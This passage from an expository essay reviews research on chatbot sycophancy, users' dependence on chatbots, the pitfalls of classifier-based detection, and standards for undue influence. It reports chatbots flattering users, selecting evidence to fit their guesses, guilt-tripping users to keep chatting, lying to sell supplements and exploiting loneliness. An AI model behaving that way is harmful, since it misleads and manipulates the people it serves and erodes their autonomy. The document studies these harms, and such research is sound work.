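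Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how selected facts can increase certainty without any flattery. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule for generating numbers and thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or any whole numbers. A chatbot gives three examples, all even. If it drew them at random from the numbers the rule allows, the second rule would produce three even numbers only one time in eight, so the user should now be 89% sure of the first:

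0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/8) = 0.89

But if the chatbot chose examples to fit the user's guess, the examples would be even numbers under either rule, and the user should still be 50% confident. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose the examples will reason correctly and still become too confident. In an experiment with a similar task, participants who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds.

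### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | Conversations labelled non-sycophantic, not randomised | Feminism | No association with opinion change |
| Jiang and colleagues | Opposing statement instead of a chatbot | 50 controversies | No detectable effect on how far opinions moved |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving chatbot | Personal conflicts | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |
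| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable chatbot, ordinary chatbot, chat about pets | Politics | More extreme and more certain |

The topic alone can't explain the pattern, because Rathje and colleagues found effects on political attitudes and Frantzi and colleagues did not. But the topic probably matters somewhat. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which people might change their judgment, and a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for contradicting the user. Many people, by contrast, have been hearing arguments about feminism for years.

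The outcome a study measures also matters, because a person can become more certain without changing sides. But the comparison it uses seems to matter most, and two further studies show why.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral chatbot that Cheng and colleagues left out. Over three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The chatbots had identical instructions on tone and format. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that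 person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one.

These results suggest that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, but they don't prove it, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right. If people take neutral replies as approval, the neutral chatbot may also have had a mildly sycophantic effect, which would make the measured difference too small.

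*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how the same data can lead to different conclusions. Its 1,500 participants each made economic decisions, such as how much money to give to someone else, in ten of 30 possible tasks. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

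The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. It still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because its advice contained useful information. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, and its users were no further apart than people who had no chat. So sycophancy affected people's decisions, but a researcher who compared the sycophantic chatbot only with no chatbot would have missed this effect.

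Their participants also became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, they became more accurate too, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some of the added confidence was therefore justified, and a measure that attributed all of it to sycophancy would penalise a chatbot for giving good advice.

I think these experiments together show that strong sycophancy can influence users, at least compared with a chatbot that challenges them. The evidence that ordinary chatbots do so is weaker. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbots without special instructions in Rathje and colleagues' work had no effect on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own more sycophantic chatbot was also much more sycophantic than the 102 commercial and open models they compared it with. But Cheng and colleagues report that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users'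 actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

### Possible markers in the user's messages

Researchers who can't run an experiment have to look for signs of sycophancy-driven agreement in the text. The obvious candidates all have innocent explanations, and each needs a different comparison:

| Marker | Innocent explanation | Comparison that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement phrases, such as "exactly" | The chatbot is right, or the user is polite | Sycophantic and neutral replies to the same request |
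| Fewer hedges | The user has learned something, or the subject has become easier | Replies with the same facts, with and without affirmation |
| Fewer challenges | The answers are better | Sycophantic and neutral replies that contain the same deliberate mistake |
| Repeated requests for validation | The user was anxious to begin with | Later requests after sycophantic and neutral replies, among users randomly assigned to each |
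| Escalating claims | The user's project is making progress | Replies that affirm a claim and replies that ask for evidence |

Agreement phrases have come closest to being tested against belief ratings, with discouraging results. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label whether participants shifted their stance from one message to the next. It found shifts fairly often early in the debates and less often later, but participants' final ratings differed little from the control group's. Some of these shifts were probably concessions made for the sake of the discussion. The researchers checked the labels only against one person's reading of 25 conversations.

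The chatbot's style affects how much users hedge. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites an experiment by Komura and Nomura in which the chatbot's dialogue style changed some features of how users wrote about themselves. A user may drop "maybe" and "I guess" because a chatty chatbot invites casual answers. The comparison in the table therefore needs replies that match in length and tone as well as in facts. None of the experiments described here tested whether users who hedge less after flattery also rate themselves as more certain.

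Challenges are easier to count, but how often they occur depends on the task and the person. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified users' reactions to 489,283 chatbot replies as accepting, checking or challenging. When users were looking for information, refusals were associated with more challenges. In technical help, expressions of uncertainty were associated with checking rather than challenging. A chatbot that refuses less will therefore probably receive fewer challenges, even if its users think as critically as before.

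Challenges also seem to persist from one message to the next, but Biswas and Lin found that this persistence became much smaller once they accounted for some conversations containing far more scrutiny than others. The persistence is therefore weak evidence that a user who stops challenging has been lulled into accepting everything. A researcher should look for a drop in challenges within a conversation and compare it with the drop in conversations with a neutral chatbot, since people may also stop arguing because they are tired.

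The test is more reliable if the neutral and sycophantic chatbots make the same deliberate mistake. Suppose both tell users that their car's warranty lasts twelve years, when their papers say ten. If 40% of users correct the neutral chatbot and 25% correct the sycophantic one, better answers can't explain the difference. Politeness still could, since people may not want to correct a chatbot that has just praised them. Asking everyone afterwards how long the warranty lasts would show who had believed the mistake.

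Requests for validation are often implicit. A woman who writes "I stopped answering my sister's calls because she never listens, is that understandable?" is seeking validation, unlike one who asks how people usually repair a relationship with a sibling. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) uses pairs of questions like these, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers reviewed. Such pairs can test whether a rater recognises the two kinds of request, but they can't show that sycophancy causes people to seek validation, because no user wrote them and GPT-4o was instructed to make them differ. Causation may well run the other way, with anxious users drawing more reassurance from the chatbot.

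The case for treating escalating claims as a sign of sycophancy is mostly theoretical. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which a user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In this model, even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally can spiral into delusion. Real logs contain similar sequences, but in the delusional chats that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot itself often extrapolated from a user's idea. A user who then calls the idea revolutionary may only be repeating the chatbot's word, so researchers should at least check whether the user or the chatbot made each bolder claim first.

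The letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that whether users still acknowledge their own part in a conflict might be a better marker than these five. Its advantage is that it responded to randomised sycophancy in the same experiments in which people's ratings of their own rightness changed. Researchers would still need to show that it works in messages to a chatbot, and that the people who stop acknowledging fault are the ones who feel more justified.

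### One request, two replies

The most direct way to measure agreement produced by sycophancy is to answer the same request in two ways and compare what users write next. Suppose 800 people in similar positions tell a chatbot that they are leaning towards replacing an old car and ask whether that makes sense.

Half of these users, chosen at random, receive a neutral reply. The chatbot gives the price of the repair and the likely loss in value of a new car, mentions that a new car would come with a warranty, and says that the choice depends on how long they want to keep the car. The other half receive the same facts, but the chatbot adds that replacing the car is clearly the right decision and that they have thought it through very well. In both replies, the chatbot ends by asking what the user plans to do next.

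After the neutral reply, one user writes "Maybe I'll get a second quote first." After the sycophantic reply, another writes "I'm going to the dealer on Saturday." A rater labels each message as committed to a new car or not. With invented results:

| Reply | Users | Committed to a new car |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Neutral | 400 | 180 (45%) |

The average effect of the added affirmation on what users write is a difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22.

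The result also limits the share of individual commitments that could be due to sycophancy. Commitment was 15 percentage points lower after the neutral reply, so at least a quarter (15 / 60) of the 60% who committed after the sycophantic reply would not have done so after the neutral one. If affirmation never makes anyone less committed, the share is exactly a quarter. But if some people find flattery suspicious and back away, affirmation must have won over more people to produce the same difference. The largest possible share is 55 / 60, or 92%, because 55% of users would not have committed after the neutral reply.

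So even with a perfectly run experiment, a researcher who reads "I'm going to the dealer on Saturday" can say only that the chance that sycophancy caused it is between 25% and 92%. Without the experiment, the lower limit would be zero. The same calculation for Cheng and colleagues' letters gives at least 50%, because half of the letters in the sycophantic condition contained no apology or admission of fault, compared with a quarter in the other condition. Part of that 50% may again be due to the other chatbot's disapproval.

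Both replies need the closing question because, without it, users could easily answer the affirmation with "exactly", while the neutral reply would give them nothing to agree with. A count of agreement phrases would then differ between the groups even if their beliefs were identical. The rater should also see only the user's messages, so that it can't count the flattery as evidence.

The researchers would also have to ask both groups how sure they are that they should replace the car. If people who got the sycophantic reply sounded more committed in their messages but did not rate themselves as more sure, the reply would have changed only how they talk to the chatbot.

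Researchers can check the marker across requests but not person by person, because nobody's individual effect is observable. They can repeat the experiment with many different requests and test whether sycophancy changes users' ratings most on the requests where it changes their messages most. Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks would be a good starting point, although with 30 pairs of effects, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Each task would also need several hundred people to keep sampling error small.

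## Detecting dependence

The experiments on sycophancy look at what people write after one reply or a few conversations. Dependence takes longer to develop, so measuring it requires following the same person for weeks. Even then, the text may contain no sign of it, because someone who can't send an email without first showing it to a chatbot may never type anything except the emails.

### What dependence scales ask

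Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to people in a four-week trial of ChatGPT. On both, people rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and their score is the average.

The first scale measures emotional dependence with five statements adapted from a questionnaire about dependence on other people. They include always needing the chatbot to be available and being unable to bear losing it. The second measures problematic use with eleven statements, such as losing sleep because of the chatbot, hiding the extent of one's use from family, and trying and failing to cut down.

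Averaging can hide the most serious answers. Someone who fully agrees that they have failed to cut down and have lost interest in things they used to enjoy, but fully disagrees with the other nine statements, scores 19/11, or 1.73. Someone who leans towards disagreeing with every statement, answering 2 each time, scores higher, at 2.

It is easy to confuse dependence with three other states:

| State | Invented example |
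|---|---|
| Heavy use | A programmer works with a chatbot for six hours a day and forgets about it at weekends |
| Attachment | A widower tells a chatbot about his day because it comforts him, and still sees his friends |
| Reliance for tasks | An accountant has a chatbot draft every letter, but could easily write them herself |
| Dependence | A student has tried to stop consulting a chatbot before every decision, and can't |

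Hours of use alone don't show whether someone is dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, questionnaire items about craving or withdrawal may mix up emotional and practical dependence. For example, someone who gets anxious when the chatbot is unavailable may miss its company or may need it to meet a work deadline.

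Impram, Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of chatbots and robots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The studies showed bonds that mattered to people, but did not establish attachment or addiction as the reviewers defined them. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) explains the criteria. The reviewers used a strict definition of attachment, in which people want to stay close to the chatbot, turn to it in distress, treat it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. For addiction, they looked for loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite harm.

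The researchers' set of studies was not exhaustive, and they no longer had the records of their original search. Their conclusion also concerns only what the studies measured, so it doesn't show that dependence is rare. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, similarly rates the evidence as weaker in 16 of 22 empirical papers and as only moderate in the other six.

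### Leaving one's beliefs to a chatbot

People can also come to rely on a chatbot for what they think. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish this from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving passwords on a computer so as not to have to remember them. A belief guides what a person does and how they reason, and a stored password doesn't. In full, *belief offloading* meets three conditions:

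- *Uptake*: the person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- *Formation*: they reason from the belief or act on it.
- *Integration*: the belief continues to guide them later and in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and is told to try Waitrose, a rather upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see themselves as part of a posh crowd, although their own values might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. They treat offloading as a matter of degree, so the first visit may already count as partial offloading.

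A single transcript can't establish any of the three conditions with much confidence. Uptake depends on what the person would have believed without the AI, which the transcript doesn't show. Sycophancy-driven agreement is hard to detect for the same reason. The visits to Waitrose happen outside the chat. Integration is the easiest to look for in text, if researchers have conversations from several months. If the man with the old car later writes "since old cars are usually worth repairing, which garage should I use?", he is treating the chatbot's earlier argument as settled, though he may have heard the same from his mechanic in the meantime.

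Offloading one belief to a chatbot is also different from depending on it for one's beliefs generally. A better sign of dependence might be a user's shift from offering opinions and asking for objections to asking only what to think. None of the studies described here has tested this sign.

### Twenty-five classifiers on three million conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a large attempt by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab to detect emotional reliance in text. They wrote 25 prompts that each make a language model act as a classifier, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure".

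Five classifiers first check whether a conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If a relevant one flags the conversation, more specific classifiers check for particular signs. Twelve of these cover the user's messages, checking for signs such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, fear of addiction, or a preference for the chatbot over people. Six cover the chatbot's messages, and two cover exchanges between them. Because most conversations don't go past the first stage, the researchers needed only about 36 million classifications for over 3 million conversations, or about 12 each.

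Phang and colleagues checked each classifier only against what they describe as a small set of internal examples, and they give neither the number of examples nor the error rates. To protect privacy, nobody read the users' conversations. The researchers present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgments of individual conversations. But without the error rates, readers can't tell how accurate those statistics are.

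They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often.

The signs were very unevenly distributed among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, most people triggered them in less than about 1% of conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. Averages over a whole platform could easily miss a change in this small group.

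The researchers also tracked power users over time. The share of flagged conversations stayed level or fell for most users, but rose for a minority. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because each person joined the group on an unusually busy day.

### Do the flags match what users report?

In November 2024, Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from power users. They could compare survey answers with classifier results for only about 400 people. Conversations of people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, particularly those for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. The researchers also report that emotional signs in conversations were related to distress about changes to the model.

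This is some evidence that the classifiers detect more than noise, but it is hard to say how much. The researchers give an average for each survey answer but no correlation. With five answers, the groups average about 80 people each, and those for rare answers are smaller. People also chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was at first available only on phones. More importantly, calling a chatbot a friend may indicate attachment, but it doesn't show that the user would struggle to use it less.

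The trial offers a better criterion because its participants filled in the dependence questionnaires. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people and paid participants $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which produced 31,857 conversations. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Only 981 people finished, and losing the other 61% may have left the groups less alike than they were at the start.

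Participants who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often, and those with more social contact triggered them less. The researchers saw no similar pattern for participants' early scores on emotional dependence or problematic use. The classifiers seem to have picked up loneliness better than dependence, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to detect dependence from text.

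This may be partly because there were few severely dependent participants for a classifier to detect. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the minimum of 1. Even the heaviest user averaged only about 28 minutes a day with the chatbot.

Another test is to compare the trial's conditions. If emotional language indicates dependence, conditions with more of it should also have higher dependence scores. The last column shows Fang and colleagues' regression coefficients.

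| Comparison | Emotional signs in the text | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | More | −0.06 |
| Text instead of the neutral voice | More | +0.07 |
| Text instead of the engaging voice | More | +0.11 |

The two comparisons of text with voice fit the expectation, but the comparison of topics contradicts it. Anyone asked to talk about their most treasured memory will use emotional language, so a classifier score can rise when the topic changes even though dependence has fallen.

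These coefficients are small for a five-point scale. They are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the conditions affected. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort a randomised comparison, so it isn't certain that voice itself reduced dependence.

Personal talk may be a better sign of a user's unhappiness than of dependence. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Confiding in a chatbot may have made them unhappier, but unhappy people also have more to confide.

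### Long conversations collect false flags

In the trial, Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if a classifier answered "yes" for any one of its messages or exchanges. This makes long conversations look more emotional even if nothing in them is. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of messages and its errors are independent, the chance that a conversation with n messages gets at least one false flag is

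1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages as showing dependence, and one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. It will wrongly flag about 7% of conversations with 14 messages and 63% of those with 200. The longer conversations will be about nine times as likely to be flagged, even if none of the users is dependent. Heavy users in the trial tended to have longer conversations, so this scoring rule will create part of any relationship found between flags and hours of use.

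Phang and colleagues were aware of this and propose a correction. It asks how likely a sample of K messages from the conversation would be to contain at least one flag. If the classifier judged N messages and flagged m of them, the adjusted score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their original score of 1 or 0. The next table uses K = 14 and the same error rate of 0.5%.

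| Messages | Chance of a false flag | Average adjusted score from false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 14 | 7% | 7% |
| 50 | 22% | 7% |
| 200 | 63% | 7% |

The correction makes the errors equal for all conversations of at least 14 messages, but doesn't remove them. It also lowers the score for real signs of dependence in longer conversations. If a user writes "I can't cope without you" once, the adjusted score is 1 in a conversation of 14 messages but 14/200, or 0.07, in a conversation of 200.

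The correction also fails when errors cluster. Suppose a user spends 200 messages writing a love story with the chatbot, and the classifier mistakes 50 of them for the user's own feelings. The adjusted score would still be about 0.98. The prompts tell the classifier to ignore fiction, but the researchers don't report how well it does so.

When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial, heavier users still triggered the classifiers more often, though the difference was smaller for the heaviest users. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole relationship. Their main results use the uncorrected scores. For the platform conversations, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. A long conversation still gives the model more chances to find something.

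Fang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by reporting the share of messages that a classifier flags. At an error rate of 0.5%, that share is inflated by about half a percentage point, however long the conversation is. But a user who mentions being lonely once and then discusses recipes for an hour will have a very low share, so it makes sense to report the number of flagged messages as well.

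### Does the text add anything to hours of use?

In the trial, more daily use went with more emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.10), more problematic use (0.04), more loneliness and less contact with other people. Phang and colleagues also found that total time spent predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor. If the classifiers mostly indicate who spends a lot of time with the chatbot, a company could get the same information from its usage logs, without a language model.

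Neither paper describes the test that would settle this, which is to predict people's final dependence from their early dependence and hours of use, then measure how much adding the classifier scores improves the prediction. The test has to include early dependence because it strongly predicted final dependence, with a coefficient of 0.76.

An invented example shows why the relationship between the text and the hours matters. Suppose that hours of use correlate with dependence at 0.30, and a text score correlates with it at 0.25. With r₁ and r₂ for these two correlations and r₁₂ for the correlation between hours and the text score, the share of the variation in dependence that both together explain is

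(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Hours alone explain 9.0% of the variance. If the text score correlates with hours at 0.60, it is almost useless, because adding it raises this figure to only 9.8%. If the correlation is 0.10, the text score is fairly useful, raising the figure to 13.9%.

Measuring usage time poorly can make language seem better at predicting dependence than it is. In text chats, Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages as time spent if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. A user who spent five minutes writing a message about a breakup would be credited with 15 seconds. This may be why participants who used text averaged only 4.35 minutes a day, although they were required to spend at least five. Emotional language could then predict dependence partly because it reflects time that the measure missed.

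Hours of use alone are not a good measure of dependence. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in which social chatbot use predicted later loneliness and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. The programmer in the first table would also have more hours than almost any lonely user.

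Text is most likely to help distinguish dependent users from others who spend a similar amount of time with a chatbot. A researcher could take users who spend about two hours a day with one and test whether the classifiers separate those with high dependence scores from the rest. Usage logs might also contain better signs of dependence than total time. Someone who deletes the app, reinstalls it two days later and does the same again the next month has probably tried to stop, even if they never mention it to the chatbot.

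### When the chatbot changes

Dependence questionnaires ask people to imagine losing a chatbot, but a software update can cause something close to a real loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such updates by De Freitas and colleagues. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. The researchers classified 54,861 posts on the Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each update.

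The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and about 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These posts can reveal dependence that everyday conversations might not, because a person who chats cheerfully with the same companion every evening has no reason to write that they couldn't bear to lose it. The updates probably caused much of the change, since they came two and a half years apart and each forum became more negative after its own update.

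But the rise in negative posts doesn't measure how many users were attached, let alone dependent. People complain when any product they pay for loses a feature. Upset users are also more likely to post, so the forums may have had different authors before and after the updates. Comparing posts by the same people would remove that problem. De Freitas also notes that the study used only linguistic markers, with no clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are not typical of all users.

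Grief can also be a normal response to losing something important. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* therefore proposes separating how strong an attachment is from how hard it is to adapt when the relationship changes. Someone who is sad for a week and then gets on with their life was attached. If someone still can't sleep or work properly two months later, dependence is a more plausible explanation, though they may have had other problems too.

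An update could provide a good test of a text measure. Researchers would score people's conversations beforehand, ask the same people several weeks later how they had coped, and check whether the scores predicted their answers better than hours of use did. An outage would be an even cleaner test because it removes the chatbot without changing its personality. One of Phang and colleagues' classifiers flags distress about outages, but users can tell the chatbot about an outage only after it ends.

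Researchers could also test directly whether people find it hard to stop. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes an experiment in which young adults in Bogotá found using generative AI more rewarding than money under certain conditions. A similar study could pay people to avoid chatbots for a week and record who succeeds. That would be a better test of dependence than asking whether they regard the chatbot as a friend.

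### Dependence that never appears in the chat

Some dependent users may never write anything emotional. Fang and colleagues found that high emotional dependence and problematic use were associated with heavy use, impersonal conversations and requests for advice or explanations. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, impersonal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than freely chosen topics. They suggest that such users may be losing confidence in their own decisions, but did not test this. They caution that these characteristics need not occur together in the same person.

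Suppose a manager asks a chatbot every morning how to answer his colleagues. His messages are short, polite and entirely about work, so classifiers for affection and loneliness would not flag him. A rater could notice that he asks about simpler and simpler decisions, but that might just be because he has become busier.

Most of the damage that the questionnaire on problematic use covers happens outside the user's conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot has no record of a missed night's sleep, an abandoned hobby or a lie to a partner unless the user mentions it. A person who hides their use from their family may have little reason to tell the chatbot that they do. The chatbot also doesn't see complaints made on other apps, such as a sister's message that the user never calls any more.

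Self-reports, in turn, may miss behaviour that appears in chat logs. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some students may have been unaware of it or embarrassed to admit it. The researchers may also have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship. The researchers would need to ask the students about specific conversations to find out which explanation is right.

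Usage logs and transcripts also usually cover only one company's chatbot. If a dependent user's long evening conversations suddenly stop, the company may conclude that he has recovered when he has actually switched to a competitor's chatbot.

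## Deciding whether an influence was undue

A woman believes that antibiotics cure colds. A chatbot explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics work only against bacteria. A man believes that his diet gives him all the vitamins he needs. A supplement seller's chatbot tells him, falsely, that modern vegetables contain almost no vitamins, and he takes out a subscription for 60 euros a month. Both people type "Oh, I didn't know that. Thanks!", and their ratings of their original beliefs fall from 80 to 20.

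Even a perfect measure of belief change would give these two invented users the same score, because their beliefs changed by the same amount. Most people would say that only the man has grounds for complaint. To justify that judgment, a researcher needs a standard for what makes an influence undue, and the standards that philosophers, lawyers and political scientists use can lead to different conclusions about the same conversation.

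### Hidden influence that exploits a weakness

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves. So a chatbot that secretly plays on someone's fears to get them to save for retirement is still manipulating them. According to Shen and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Noggle similarly regards manipulation as covert influence that bypasses reason and undermines autonomy.

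Manipulation differs from coercion in that it is hidden from the person being influenced. A manipulated person thinks the decision was their own, whereas someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they are doing it.

Some influence that looks manipulative is done openly. When a companion chatbot writes "After everything we've shared, you're just going to leave?", the user may recognise the guilt trip and still give in to it. Manipulation could instead be defined as careless rather than hidden influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons. This would also cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter because users reward it, even though nobody gave it a secret goal.

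The best evidence of a hidden aim is in the operator's instructions, which users normally can't see. The chatbot's words can show that it exploited a weakness, for example if a user mentions being lonely and the chatbot uses this to keep them talking. The words are weaker evidence of a hidden aim, because a chatbot told to recommend its owner's products may write the same sentence as one that recommends them on their merits. Still, readers of the PUPPET conversations could usually recognise a hidden aim.

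### The legal doctrine of undue influence

Courts face similar questions when, for example, a carer persuades an elderly patient to sign over a house. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that makes someone act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming their free will, and that results in inequity. A court has to consider four factors:

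- *Vulnerability*, such as illness, isolation, emotional distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it.
- *Apparent authority*, such as that of a relative, a doctor or an expert.
- *Tactics*, such as affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy or control over the person's access to information.
- *Fairness of the result*, including what the person paid for what they received, and how far the decision departed from their earlier intentions.

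An unfair result alone is not enough to establish undue influence. In *Undue Influence*, training material on protecting vulnerable adults, Quinn and Heisler (2019) explain that a judge can find undue influence without all four factors being present.

The statute requires an act or a failure to act, so the man's subscription could count as undue influence, but the woman's new belief about antibiotics couldn't, whatever the chatbot had done.

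Transcripts can provide a fair amount of the evidence for this standard. If a user types that her husband died last month and the chatbot then sells her something, its operator can't easily claim that nobody could have known she was vulnerable. The chatbot's messages also show whether it claimed expertise or rushed her. Evidence of what she paid and whether the product was worth it usually has to come from elsewhere.

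It is less clear that a chatbot can overpower anyone. A handout from San Diego State University gives a court's view that undue influence is essentially excessive pressure by a dominant person over a servient one. Most users can close a chat window more easily than a patient can escape a carer who controls her medication, though someone who depends on the chatbot may find it much harder.

### Whether the belief is accurate

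A simpler standard is whether the person ends up closer to the truth. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists common worries about AI influence, including that it may be disconnected from the truth and may crowd out better sources. By this standard, the woman with the cold has benefited and the man with the vitamins has not.

The evidence comes mostly from outside the transcript, from sources that establish the facts. The chatbot's words supply the claims to check, and the user's words may show which of them the user accepted. The check has to cover how confident the user is as well as which side they take. For example, if the evidence makes a claim 70% likely and a chatbot raises a user's confidence in it from 60% to 95%, the user is on the right side throughout but goes from 10 points too doubtful to 25 points too sure.

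Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the influence was fair. According to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. Conversely, a chatbot can pass on an outdated medical recommendation without manipulating anyone. Many questions, such as whether to move closer to one's parents, have no correct answer to check against.

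### Whether the person would endorse the change

Another approach counts an influence as acceptable if the person affected would endorse it after thinking clearly about it, with full knowledge of what the chatbot did and why. This allows for people wanting different things, but a transcript won't show whether the user would endorse the influence unless they later learn about it and return to discuss it. Even regret, which Sharma and colleagues treated as a sign of distorted actions, may only mean that the action turned out badly.

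Researchers can tell participants how they were influenced and then ask them to rate their beliefs again. Shen and colleagues told their participants about the hidden incentives at the end of the study, but only after collecting the final belief ratings. Another rating after that would have shown how much of the change people wanted to keep. For example, if the average rating rises from 40 to 60 during a conversation and falls to 45 after participants learn that the chatbot was steering them, they have kept a quarter of the change.

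The missing three quarters wouldn't necessarily measure undue influence. Some people will reject good advice because they're angry about the trick, and others will defend a purchase because they have already made it. Waiting a week and showing people the strongest arguments on both sides might reduce these problems, but the researchers would have to decide which arguments are strongest.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

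Organised public deliberation is one way to estimate what people would think after reflection. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens first answers questions about policy. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the questions again.

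Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots move opinion in the same direction. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 were about US politics, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade.

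The average change in opinion on a proposal after talking to a chatbot was positively associated with the average change after deliberation (p = 0.02 for political proposals and 0.01 for proposals about chatbots). If each proposal counts as one independent observation, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.43 and 0.42. If the average changes follow a bell curve around zero, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that chatbots and deliberation moved opinion in the same direction on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. The true agreement may be higher, because both sets of averages contain sampling error.

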